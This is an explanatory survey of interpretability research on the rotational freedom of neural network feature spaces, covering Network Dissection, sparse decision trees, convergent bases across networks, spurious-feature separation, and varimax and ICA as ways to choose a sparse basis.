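# Sparse and disentangled feature bases in classifier representations

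## A classifier's feature space and its freedom of rotation

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Most of its layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer computes a score for each class from them. To learn what a network has learned, researchers often take one feature at a time, say feature 37, collect the images on which it is largest, and look for what those images have in common. This assumes that feature 37 is a sensible unit to study, but the list of features is also a point in a space, and one can describe the same point along other axes. Research on sparse and disentangled feature bases studies whether some choice of axes makes the features easier to understand, with few of them active at once and each carrying a meaning that people can name. Researchers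 cannot answer this from the classifier's predictions, as one line of algebra shows.

### Why the predictions do not fix the axes

Write f(x) for the features of an input x, a vector of d numbers. The space of all such vectors is the feature space, and its native axes are the coordinates the network itself uses, one per unit. Each class c has a weight vector w_c, also of d numbers. The score of class c, its logit, is the dot product w_c·f(x): multiply matching entries and add them up. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. (Most networks also add a constant to each logit. It plays no part in what follows.)

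Now take any invertible d × d matrix A. Replace the features f(x) by A f(x), and replace each weight vector w_c by A⁻ᵀw_c, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new logit is

(A⁻ᵀw_c)ᵀ(A f(x)) = w_cᵀA⁻¹A f(x) = w_cᵀf(x),

which is the old one. This holds for every class and every input, so the probabilities, the accuracy and the classification loss all stay as they were. A may stretch the space, shear it or turn it.

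Conversely, under certain conditions, a classifier's outputs determine its features, but only up to a linear map. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two classifiers that give identical logits on a set of inputs. If the features of those inputs span all d dimensions, and both sets of class weights do too, then exactly one invertible matrix A connects the classifiers in the way just described. The proof picks d classes with linearly independent weights, whose logits give d equations that determine the feature vector uniquely. If only the probabilities agree, the class weights can also differ by a shared vector, because adding the same vector to every w_c shifts all the logits of an input by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. If the logits differ by at most ε in root mean square, a linear map takes one set of features to within ε/σ of the other, where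 σ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the second weight matrix.

Training usually narrows this freedom. Most training runs add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (an L2 penalty, or weight decay), and a shear or a stretch changes that sum. In *GaugeQuant*, a paper on compressing language models, Bento and Seabra (2026) prove that replacing W with WM preserves the sum of squares for every weight matrix W only if MMᵀ is the identity. If MMᵀ − I were not zero, it would have a unit eigenvector v with a nonzero eigenvalue, and multiplying by M would change the penalty of a weight matrix whose only row is v by that eigenvalue. The matrices with MMᵀ = I are the rotations and reflections. Each is its own inverse transpose, so features and class weights turn together. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same narrowing in deep linear networks, which have no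 nonlinear steps. The plain loss allows any invertible matrix between two neighbouring layers, and adding an L2 penalty leaves only the orthogonal ones.

The second reason to use only rotations matters more for interpretation. If sparsity is measured by how small the coordinates are, dividing all the features by ten and multiplying the class weights by ten improves the score without making the features any sparser. Rotations prevent this because they preserve lengths and angles.

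The remaining freedom is large. Bento and Seabra build their rotations with the formula (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, where S is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that it equals minus its own transpose. The diagonal of S is zero and the entries below it are the negatives of those above, so S has d(d − 1)/2 free entries. In two dimensions, the single free entry sets the rotation angle. For d = 512, a common size for an image classifier, there are 130,816 free entries. Including reflections doubles the set of allowed matrices without adding a parameter. A general invertible 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 free entries, so weight decay removes about half of the original freedom.

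### A rotation by 45 degrees

A two-dimensional example shows what a rotation changes. Suppose one input has features f = (2, 0), and the two classes have weights w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). We then rotate the feature vector and both weight vectors by 45 degrees.

| | Native axes | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Features f | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Class weights w₁ | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Class weights w₂ | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
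| Logits | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| L2 length of f | 2 | 2 |
| L1 length of f | 2 | 2.83 |
| Largest coordinate of f | 2 | 1.41 |

The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 88 percent in both columns. The L2 length of the features (the square root of the sum of squares) stays at 2, while their L1 length (the sum of absolute values) rises from 2 to 2.83.

Researchers use the L1 length to measure sparsity because, among vectors of a given L2 length, it is smallest when only one coordinate is nonzero and largest when all coordinates have equal magnitude. In 512 dimensions, the two extremes differ by a factor of about 22.6. Rotation changes the L1 length but not the loss, so one can choose the rotation that minimises the L1 length without losing accuracy.

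Engineers already use the same freedom for the opposite purpose. Bento and Seabra want activations without large outliers, because an outlier wastes precision when a computer stores the numbers in four bits. In the table above, they would prefer the right-hand column, where the largest coordinate has fallen to 1.41. They add a training term that penalises large coordinates and let it adjust only the rotations, at two places inside each layer of a language model. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) at full precision was 9.56 both with the learned rotations and for a control model trained equally long without them. With weights cut to four bits, it was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without. These figures come from a single window of 2,048 tokens, so their exact size means little, but the pattern fits the algebra, which predicts that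 the rotation makes no difference until some criterion outside the loss depends on the axes.

A sceptic could argue that if a property appears along one set of axes and vanishes along another while the classifier behaves identically, the property may belong to the description rather than to what the network represents. Lee and Kondor argue along these lines. They study probes, small models trained on a network's activations to detect some property, and require that a change of coordinates always turn a probe into another member of the same family. Linear probes meet this requirement, but sparse polynomial probes do not, since a polynomial with few terms in one basis generally has many in another. In their test, sparse polynomial probes failed under a change of coordinates that full quadratic probes accommodated to machine precision. They add that considering only one trained network does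 not solve the problem, because its coordinates are still not intrinsic to the information.

The objection applies more strongly to some claims of sparsity than to others. A claim that the features are sparse along the native axes depends on the coordinates one starts from. Rotating the features beforehand does not affect a claim about which directions form their sparsest basis, because a search for the rotation that minimizes the features' L1 length will still arrive at the same final coordinates, up to order and signs, provided there is only one best answer. The result depends on the shape of the cloud of feature vectors, but it does not show whether the directions found are meaningful.

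### Where the freedom stops

The derivation takes the features as given and changes only how they are described, so it does not show that the network could have produced the rotated features itself. Many layers end in a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If a second input has features (0, 2), the 45-degree rotation sends them to (−1.41, 1.41), and no ReLU can output −1.41.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identify the matrices that have the same effect when applied before a ReLU as some invertible matrix applied after it. These are the matrices that only reorder the coordinates and multiply them by positive numbers. To test this, they transformed the weights just before a ReLU in a five-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then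 froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation, for which no later matrix can compensate on all inputs.

How restrictive this is depends on the architecture. When only linear operations surround the features, the neighbouring weights can absorb a rotation completely. Bento and Seabra merge theirs into the attention layers of a language model, which adds no computation when the model runs. The other half of each layer contains an elementwise nonlinearity that prevents this, so the rotation has to remain as an extra multiplication, which increased that block's computation time by 3.2 to 5.1 percent.

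A reader of the feature space can always rotate the features after the network has computed them and let the next layer undo the rotation. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula: if the rest of the network computes g(f(x)), then a network that receives the rotated features r = Q f(x) and computes g(Qᵀr) has exactly the same power to discriminate between classes. Training may well still align meaningful features with the native axes, because of the architecture's ReLUs or the optimiser, so this equivalence doesn't imply that training treats all axes alike.

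Another limit is that some directions in feature space have no effect on the classifier's output. Moving a feature vector along a direction v changes the logit of class c by w_c·v. If this value is the same for all classes, every logit shifts equally and the predicted probabilities don't change. If it is zero for all classes, the logits don't change either, and v lies in the null space of the weight matrix. With 512 features and ten classes, the ten weight vectors span at most ten dimensions, so the null space has at least 502 dimensions, and the space of directions that leave the probabilities unchanged has at least 503. The uniqueness result of Lee and Kondor does not apply to such a classifier, because its class weights cannot span the feature space. The features could vary along the null space in any way, linear or nonlinear, without changing the output.

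In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these ignored directions contain anything, using five image classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They computed the null space of each final layer by singular value decomposition, then subtracted the null component from each feature vector to get a second vector with the same logits. To see what had changed, they trained a linear map from each classifier's features to CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same space. There they measured the angle by which the picture itself had moved and the change in its angle to a phrase such as "an image of a jellyfish". For ResNet50, a convolutional network, removing the null component noticeably changed the angle to the correct class name, by different amounts for different classes. For DinoViT, a transformer first trained on images without labels, the change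 was typically below one degree. When they instead pushed features of sports cars towards "jellyfish" inside the null space, with equal overall movement for every model, the angle to the target phrase changed by 12.0 degrees for ResNet50 and 5.0 for DinoViT.

The ranking of the models may partly reflect how much of each feature space is removed. ResNet50 has 2,048 features, which leaves a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions. The code that Yadid and colleagues print for DinoViT sets 1,024 features, which leaves as few as 24. Removing the null space therefore takes away at least half of ResNet50's feature space but possibly only 2 percent of DinoViT's. The meaning is also measured in CLIP's space, through a fitted map. Neither caveat undermines the basic observation that a direction can carry content people recognise without influencing the prediction. A search of the whole feature space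 for meaningful axes may therefore find some that explain nothing about the classifier's decisions.

### Sparse, disentangled, interpretable

Researchers in this area often want several good properties at once. One property can hold without the others, and much of the disagreement in later sections comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Activations are sparse when only a few features are far from zero for each input, while a decision layer is sparse when each class has non-zero weights on only a few features. An L1 penalty on the weights encourages a sparse decision layer because it tends to give solutions "with many parameters set to zero", as described in the University of Edinburgh lecture note *w10a sparsity and L1*. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng shows that for logistic regression, the two-class relative of the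 softmax layer, the number of training examples needed with an L1 penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. Which features count as irrelevant depends on the choice of axes, since a rotation mixes the irrelevant coordinates into the relevant ones.

A single rotation may not make both the activations and the decision layer sparse. Suppose the inputs have features (2, 0) or (0, 2), and the classes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The activations are sparse, but the decision layer is dense. Rotating by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), which are as sparse as possible, but both inputs then have two non-zero coordinates.

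A representation is disentangled if each coordinate varies with only one of the underlying causes of the data, called factors of variation. For an image, these include shapes, materials and light. The classic account is the review *Representation Learning* by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), which lists general assumptions about the world that a learning method might use. One is sparsity, meaning that only a small fraction of the possible factors matters for any one observation. Another is that the factors relate to one another through simple, typically linear dependencies, which anyone who puts a linear classifier on top of learned features assumes. The review presents these assumptions as aids to disentangling, but relying on sparsity doesn't guarantee that a method will find the factors. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) condenses this account,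 citing it for the requirement that good factors be sparse, disentangled and semantically meaningful.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish disentangling from invariance. An invariant feature is insensitive to some factor, whereas a disentangled representation separates the factors and discards as little information as possible. Training on class labels encourages invariance to whatever does not help tell the classes apart, so a classifier's features may lack factors that a rotation would otherwise expose. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that a linear transformation can connect truly independent factors with complex real data. They wrote this about raw observations such as pixels and about independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent directions. The doubt is weaker for the features of a deep network, which have already passed through many nonlinear layers.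 It still applies, because a rotation is a linear map and cannot straighten factors that lie along curves in feature space. Bengio and colleagues left open which training criterion would produce disentangled features.

*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) measures disentanglement by how well individual features predict known factors. Because the researcher must already know the factors, this test suits artificial images better than photographs.

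An axis is interpretable if the inputs that strongly activate it share a property that people can name, but this definition is only meaningful with a test. Bau and colleagues provide one for units in convolutional networks. They mark the image regions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5 percent and compare them with regions that human annotators have labelled with concepts such as "lamp", "wheel" or "striped". A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap divided by the combined area exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they report that other thresholds change the number of detectors without changing how networks rank. A unit that responds to something absent from the list of labels fails the test, even if its meaning would be clear to a person looking at the images.

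Features can easily have some of these properties and lack others. Coordinates for an object's size and the direction of the light would be disentangled and interpretable, but not sparse, because they would almost never be zero. A class detector, by contrast, is an axis that is active for only one class. A set of class detectors is as sparse as possible in both the activations and the decision layer, and its axes are easy to name. But these axes only repeat the labels, so they do not explain how the network recognises a jellyfish.

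There are four views on what to do with the freedom of rotation. The oldest, which Bau and colleagues defend, is that little needs to be done because training already settles on meaningful axes. The second is that a search over rotations after training can find a better basis without changing any predictions. Wang and colleagues hold the third view, that the basis should be fixed during training by a constraint that most rotations would violate, such as non-negative features. The fourth is that if networks represent more features than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition, no basis has enough axes, and interpreters need a larger set of directions from which each activation uses only a few.

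## The view that the learned axes already carry meaning

Early evidence went against the idea that training settles on meaningful axes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They first interpreted units in the usual way, by collecting the held-out images x with the largest values of φ(x)·e_i, where φ(x) is a layer's activations and e_i is the axis of unit i. They then replaced e_i with a random direction v, which mixes all the units, and collected the images with the largest φ(x)·v.

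"Intriguing properties of neural networks" found that random directions in activation space looked as meaningful as individual units. On MNIST, the paper described one unit as sensitive to a lower round stroke and one random direction as sensitive to a lower left loop. On AlexNet, the images that most strongly activated a given unit or random direction also seemed to share properties. The paper concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units," contains the semantic information.

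Szegedy and colleagues judged all of this by eye from a few rows of images, without a score. Coherent rows are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a good classifier places images of the same class close together. For any direction v, one of the ten digit classes has the largest average value along v, and the top images will tend to come from that class. They will share strokes because they show the same digit, even if v corresponds to nothing the network uses. The top images are also a tiny part of the data, and Szegedy and colleagues note that this kind of analysis does not explain how the features behave on the rest.

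Another argument, based on principle rather than pictures, is that an interpretation should not depend on the choice of coordinates. Lee and Kondor make a version of this argument when they demand that a family of probes survive a change of coordinates. Szegedy and colleagues point to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, in which directions encode relations and analogies. These vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so a single coordinate is unlikely to mean anything.

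The argument holds if training treats all rotations alike. In an image classifier with ReLUs it may not, because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Whether the native axes carry meaning therefore has to be measured.

### Counting concepts before and after a rotation

Bau and colleagues measured it with Network Dissection, a test for concept detectors that gives a score a computer can calculate for any axis, native or rotated. The concepts come from Broden, which merges five labelled image collections and covers 1,197 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the ratio of overlap to combined area between the regions where a unit is strongly active and the regions labelled with a concept. It is calculated over the whole data set rather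 than per image. Each unit is labelled with the concept that has its highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04, and otherwise gets no label. A layer's number of unique detectors is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

An IoU of 0.04 sounds very low, but a unit's most active regions cover only about 0.5 percent of the pixels, which limits how high the IoU can go. If a concept covers 5 percent of them and the unit's region lies entirely inside it, the IoU is still only 0.1. A concept that covers more than about 12.5 percent of the pixels could hardly have a detector at all. (These figures are approximate, because the sums run only over images with labels from the same category as the concept.)

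Network Dissection's labels agree fairly well with people's. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per unit, with the most activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs in 205 scene categories. In its last convolutional layer, conv5, raters confirmed human-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, a second group of raters accepted the human descriptions in 91 percent of cases, and raters accepted Network Dissection's labels in 71 percent. In the first layer, the figures were 82 and 37 percent. The second figure is so low because Broden has few names for the simple patterns those units respond to.

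With this score, they could test two explanations for interpretable units. The first is that most directions correspond to meaningful concepts, so units do too, just as random directions would. The second is that training converges on a special basis. If the first is right, rotating the basis should change which concepts appear but leave their number about the same.

They drew a rotation Q of the 256 conv5 units uniformly at random and ran Network Dissection on Qf(x). It found 80 percent fewer unique detectors than on f(x). They also rotated the features gradually, using fractional powers of Q, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew. The features discriminated between classes equally well at every rotation.

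In a longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated and extended the test. They applied full random rotations ten times to an AlexNet trained on Places365, a larger scene collection, and to one trained on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the Places365 network, which started with more.

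They also checked that a network can learn from rotated features in practice. They froze the Places365 network up to the pooling layer after conv5, rotated that layer's output at random, and retrained the three layers above from scratch. Accuracy was 50.3 percent before retraining. After retraining, it was 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it.

Zhou and colleagues' examples help explain the conflict with the earlier result. For five concepts, they compared the best single unit with the best axis of a rotated basis. In some cases, such as heads, the top images of the rotated axis look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole data set is lower than the single unit's. Someone who looked only at the top images, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would have judged the two equal.

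The 80 percent drop is in the number of different concepts detected, so it could partly reflect several rotated axes matching the same concept. It comes from conv5, several layers before the one that the final linear layer reads, and from AlexNet, which had the fewest detectors of the five architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared. An axis whose meaning has no name in Broden also scores nothing, whether it is rotated or native. These points affect the size of the drop, but they give little reason to doubt that a random rotation destroys most of the structure that the score measures.

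Other results in the journal version suggest that training creates the detectors, since object and part detectors begin to appear after about 10,000 training steps. The number of concepts with detectors also depends on how many units a layer has. When Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled conv5 to 768 units, accuracy on Places365 stayed about the same, but many more concepts had a detector. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. So at the usual width of 256 units, the native axes left out concepts that a wider layer would have separated.

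### Sparse decisions on mixed features

Network Dissection tests whether single axes match concepts people have named. Another approach tests whether a classifier can decide from only a few axes. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) did this by replacing the last part of a network with a decision tree.

A decision tree sends each input down its branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. An ordinary tree tests one feature at each split. In an oblique tree, the input goes left or right depending on the sign of a weighted sum of features. An L1 penalty on these weights, with strength λ, makes the tree use few features.

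They fine-tuned VGG16, a convolutional network, on 16 ImageNet classes, where its test error was 6.79 percent. They then trained trees on the 8,192 features of its last convolutional layer, both as they were and after multiplying the feature vector by a dense orthogonal matrix Q, which mixes all the features. An oblique tree can compensate exactly by replacing each weight vector w with Qw, so without a penalty the multiplication has no effect. But Qw generally has no zeros, even when w has many.

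| Features | λ | Features used by the tree | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.01 | 4,423 | 0.00 | 7.63 |
| Native | 1 | 1,366 | 0.00 | 7.91 |
| Native | 33 | 408 | 1.79 | 9.56 |
| Rotated | 1 | 8,192 | 0.00 | 7.91 |
| Rotated | 45 | 335 | 1.91 | 11.34 |

The comparison is cleanest at λ = 1, where both trees have a test error of 7.91 percent, but the tree on native features uses only a sixth of the features while the tree on rotated features uses all of them. As Hada and colleagues increased the penalty, the tree on native features shrank gradually. The tree on rotated features kept using every feature over a wide range of λ, then shrank abruptly at λ = 45 to a small tree with a higher error.

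The difference in error between the two sparsest trees, 9.56 percent for the native one and 11.34 percent for the rotated one, is less informative. The rotated tree uses 335 features and the native one 408, so some of the extra error may come from having fewer features. The gap amounts to about 57 of the 3,200 test images. The experiment also used only one orthogonal matrix, built from a formula with sines. Repeating it with random rotations would have shown how much the result varies.

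The sparsity also matters for the network itself. Hada and colleagues used the tree with λ = 1 to work out which features to set to zero so that every image would end at a chosen leaf. When they applied the same mask to VGG16's features, the rest of the original network assigned nearly all images to the chosen class, for each of the 16 classes. The masks depend critically on around 200 of the 8,192 features.

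This is good evidence that decisions are sparse along the native axes, but we learn little from it about what the axes mean. Hada and colleagues themselves describe identifying the concepts that such groups of features encode as an open problem. A group that controls the prediction "lion" could consist of detectors for manes and dry grass, or it could simply encode the label.

The approach also did not carry over to the simplest case, a sparse linear layer. A softmax classifier trained on the native features, with about the same sparsity as the tree (83 percent), had a test error of 9.84 percent, and masks built from its weights failed for every class. So native axes can suit a sparse tree without giving a sparse linear layer whose weights show which features belong to which class.

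### Do separate networks settle on the same axes?

If the native axes reflect structure in the data rather than accidents of one training run, networks trained separately should share some of them. One can test this without a list of concepts by comparing how the units of two networks respond to the same inputs.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, separate two questions: whether a network can work equally well in any basis, and whether different networks arrive at the same one. To test the first, they took a small convolutional network with 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the values entering a layer's nonlinearity by a random orthogonal matrix, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. They then repeated this for each subsequent layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell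 about as much as if those layers had been left at random weights. The loss grew for later layers.

This seems to contradict the retraining experiment on AlexNet, where a rotation barely hurt performance. But Zhou and colleagues rotated the features after the ReLU and pooling, so the next linear layer could reverse the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated them before the nonlinearity, which then removed information along the new axes that later layers could not recover. Godfrey and colleagues had seen the same kind of damage. The result shows that the axes matter to the computation, but an axis can matter to the computation without having a meaning that anyone could name.

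The answer to the second question was no. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, found the best one-to-one matching between their units, and measured how strongly the matched units correlated. They used ResNet20, a residual network, at widths up to 32 times the usual. The correlation stayed nearly constant as the networks widened, far below a perfect match. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

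Training can make the bases of two networks agree if the networks start with something in common. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another and froze them, the two networks' units matched much better in the later blocks. This happened both with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

So training runs do not all find the same basis. This rules out the strongest form of the view, that the native axes are the one correct division of the data into factors. A weaker form can still be true, because two networks can both have interpretable axes and still divide the same images differently. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from new random weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time.

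Networks can also share more of their axes than chance would give but still fall far short of a full match. This can be tested by comparing how well the native axes of two systems match before and after a random rotation of one of them. Khosla and colleagues ran this test in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2026). According to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), Khosla and colleagues found that native axes match better than rotated ones across vision networks, hearing networks, and the sensory cortex of the brain. This fits with the finding of Brown and colleagues, who used a pair of untrained networks as their baseline instead of a rotated copy of a trained one.

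Many standard methods for comparing networks with brains give the same answer after any rotation, so they cannot show whether the learned axes carry meaning. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, built a comparison that depends on the axes. They split brain responses and network activations into 20 non-negative components and checked which pairs of images share the same strongest component. Image networks had scored as highly similar to all three of the brain's main visual pathways under rotation-invariant methods. Under the new comparison, they were clearly similar to the ventral pathway, which handles object recognition, but much less similar to the other two. The study did not test a rotated copy of a network, so it shows only that a comparison that depends on the axes can reveal differences that rotation-invariant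 methods miss.

The most detailed figures come from language models. De Varda and colleagues compared 12 models from six families, using their activations for 627 sentences. For each unit in one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated unit in another model. They then measured each pair's correlation on the held-out sentences and averaged over all units. Finally, they randomly rotated one model's activations and repeated the procedure.

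The average correlation was 0.27 for native axes and 0.25 after a full rotation. The gap of 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs. Every pair included Pythia-160M, so the 12 results are not independent. When the partner was a second copy of Pythia-160M trained from a different random start, the native correlation rose to 0.30, while the drop after rotation stayed about the same.

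They repeated the test with targets with known meanings, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. Native axes again matched the targets better than rotated ones on average, by 0.018 for grammar and up to 0.054 for sensory properties of words. Linear readouts for these targets also concentrated their weights on fewer units in the native basis, a weaker form of the effect Hada and colleagues saw in VGG16.

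These results come from language models and apply only loosely to image classifiers. The activations are taken from the residual stream, a running total to which each block of the model adds its output. No nonlinearity acts on its coordinates individually, so there is less reason to expect meaningful axes there than in a layer of ReLUs. The preference appears anyway, which suggests that training contributes to it. In smaller models tracked through training, the gap started near zero and grew to about 0.014.

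### Spurious features that no single axis isolates

If each native axis carried one factor, one could remove an unwanted factor from a classifier by deleting the axes that carry it. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) tries this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier that relies on the background does well overall but badly on exceptions such as landbirds over water. Researchers therefore usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

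Researchers estimated how strongly each of the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet depends on bird pixels and on background pixels. They trained a linear classifier on the features that depended most on the bird, then repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the feature space.

As an alternative, they trained a linear encoder that splits the features into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background, and a remainder. Its training loss also rewards accurate reconstruction of the original features and penalises statistical dependence between the bird and background parts. A linear classifier on the bird part is still a linear classifier on the original features, so any gain comes from restricting which directions it can use.

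| Input to the linear classifier (ResNet-50) | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All native features | 83.1 | 60.2 |
| 100 native features that depend most on the bird | 88.0 | 67.7 |
| 300 rotated features that depend most on the bird | 81.4 | 55.8 |
| Bird part of the linear encoding | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| First 20 principal components of the bird part | 93.9 | 81.7 |

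Deleting native features helped, but deleting rotated ones did not. Although the table compares 100 features with 300, Darbinyan and colleagues report that the rotated features did significantly worse at every number up to 250. So the background is partly aligned with the native axes. The encoder, however, did much better than deletion, and with its principal components it came close to 82.9 percent, which they estimate is the limit for a linear classifier on these features. Bird and background were almost fully separable, along directions that mix many units.

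The comparison somewhat favors the encoder. It was trained with background labels on a version of the training set in which every group was equally common, which alone may explain part of the gain. It is also a general linear map, which has more freedom than a rotation. The results also vary between networks. With RegNetY, another convolutional network, many of the classifiers trained after deletion did as well as the one trained on the encoder's bird part, so RegNetY's axes had already separated the two factors. With DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, keeping only the features that depend most on the bird made the results worse, but the encoder still helped.

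### Beating a random basis and being the best basis

Nearly all the evidence for the native axes comes from comparing them with random ones, which are a weak baseline. If a layer's features vary equally in all directions, the correlation between an axis and a meaningful direction is the cosine of the angle between them. In 256 dimensions, a random axis typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with any given direction, and the closest of 256 random axes reaches about 0.2. A native axis 60 degrees from the meaningful direction has a cosine of 0.5. It would align much better than the closest axis in almost any random basis, but would account for only a quarter of the variance of the property it supposedly represents.

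De Varda and colleagues used gradient descent to find the rotation of a model's axes that best matched each target, which could be another model, linguistic features or brain data. On held-out data, the rotated axes matched every target better than the native axes did for all 12 models. The improvement was large for other models and linguistic features and smaller for brain data. One rotation shared by all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each.

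This shows that a better basis exists for those targets, but the search used labels to find it. The 16 tasks contain 23 quantities to predict, and a space with hundreds of dimensions can give each its own axis. The result does not show that a search without labels would find the same rotation, or that the other axes would mean anything. Changing the basis can also reduce accuracy. When Darbinyan and colleagues kept only the first 20 principal components of the original ResNet-50 features, worst-group accuracy fell to 51.3 percent, because the directions of greatest variance still contained information about the background.

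The gap may be smaller for image networks. De Varda and colleagues report that Khosla and colleagues found the native axes of convolutional networks, and those of the perceptual cortex, much closer to the best rotation than the axes of language models are. If this also holds in the layer that feeds the final linear layer, rotating the axes of a trained image classifier would gain little. Network Dissection doesn't settle this, because Bau and colleagues counted detectors only along the native axes and random rotations of them. The 80 percent drop they found shows that the native basis is far better than a typical one, but some other rotation could have even more detectors. Finding out would require a deliberate search for such a rotation, which proponents of the second view propose to do after training.

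## The view that a better basis can be found after training

Random rotations are a weak test of the native axes, so people who search for a basis after training compare the native axes with the best rotation they can find. They leave the network as it is, collect its features on many inputs, and look for an orthogonal matrix R that makes the coordinates of R f(x) as sparse as possible. The class weights rotate with the features, so accuracy cannot fall, and a failed search wastes only computing time. De Varda and colleagues found better rotations for language models, but they needed labelled targets, whereas this search uses no labels. It relies on the assumption that the rotation with the sparsest coordinates also has meaningful axes.

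### Varimax and independent component analysis

Statisticians met this problem long before neural networks. Factor analysis explains many measurements, such as the scores on a battery of tests, by a few hidden factors, and the data determine those factors only up to a rotation. Kaiser proposed a way to choose the rotation in 1958, the varimax criterion, and Rohe and Zeng returned to it in 2023. Write s_ij for the coordinate of input i on rotated axis j. Varimax picks the rotation that maximises

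V = Σ_j [ mean_i(s_ij⁴) − (mean_i(s_ij²))² ].

The bracketed term is the variance of the squared coordinates on axis j. It is large when a few inputs have very large coordinates on that axis and the rest are near zero. For example, if two inputs have features (2, 0) and (0, 2), the squared coordinates on each native axis are 4 and 0. Their variance is 4 on each axis, so V is 4 + 4 = 8. After a 45-degree rotation, every squared coordinate is 2, so V is 0.

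Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each feature vector is a linear mixture of hidden sources that vary independently. A sum of independent quantities tends to be more Gaussian (closer to a bell curve) than the quantities themselves, so ICA tries to recover the sources by looking for the axes along which the data are least Gaussian.

The method first whitens the representation and then chooses a rotation. Whitening subtracts the mean and applies a matrix K that makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. If z is a whitened vector, its covariance is the identity, and the covariance of Wz is WWᵀ. This is the identity only if W is orthogonal, so the only freedom left after whitening is a rotation.

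A common measure of distance from the Gaussian is excess kurtosis, which for a coordinate y with mean zero and variance one is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. Take two independent sources s₁ and s₂ with variance one and excess kurtosis κ, and turn the axes by an angle θ. The first new coordinate is y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ. Expanding the fourth power and dropping the terms that average to zero gives

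mean(y⁴) = (κ + 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 6 cos²θ sin²θ.

Since 3 = 3(cos²θ + sin²θ)² = 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 6 cos²θ sin²θ, subtracting 3 leaves κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). The other new coordinate has the same value.

| Angle from the sources | Laplace sources | Uniform sources | Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 15° | 2.63 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.88 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

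With Laplace sources, the excess kurtosis of each coordinate falls from 3 in the right basis to 1.5 when the basis is rotated by 45 degrees. With Gaussian sources, it is zero at every angle. No other statistic could identify the right basis either, because independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation.

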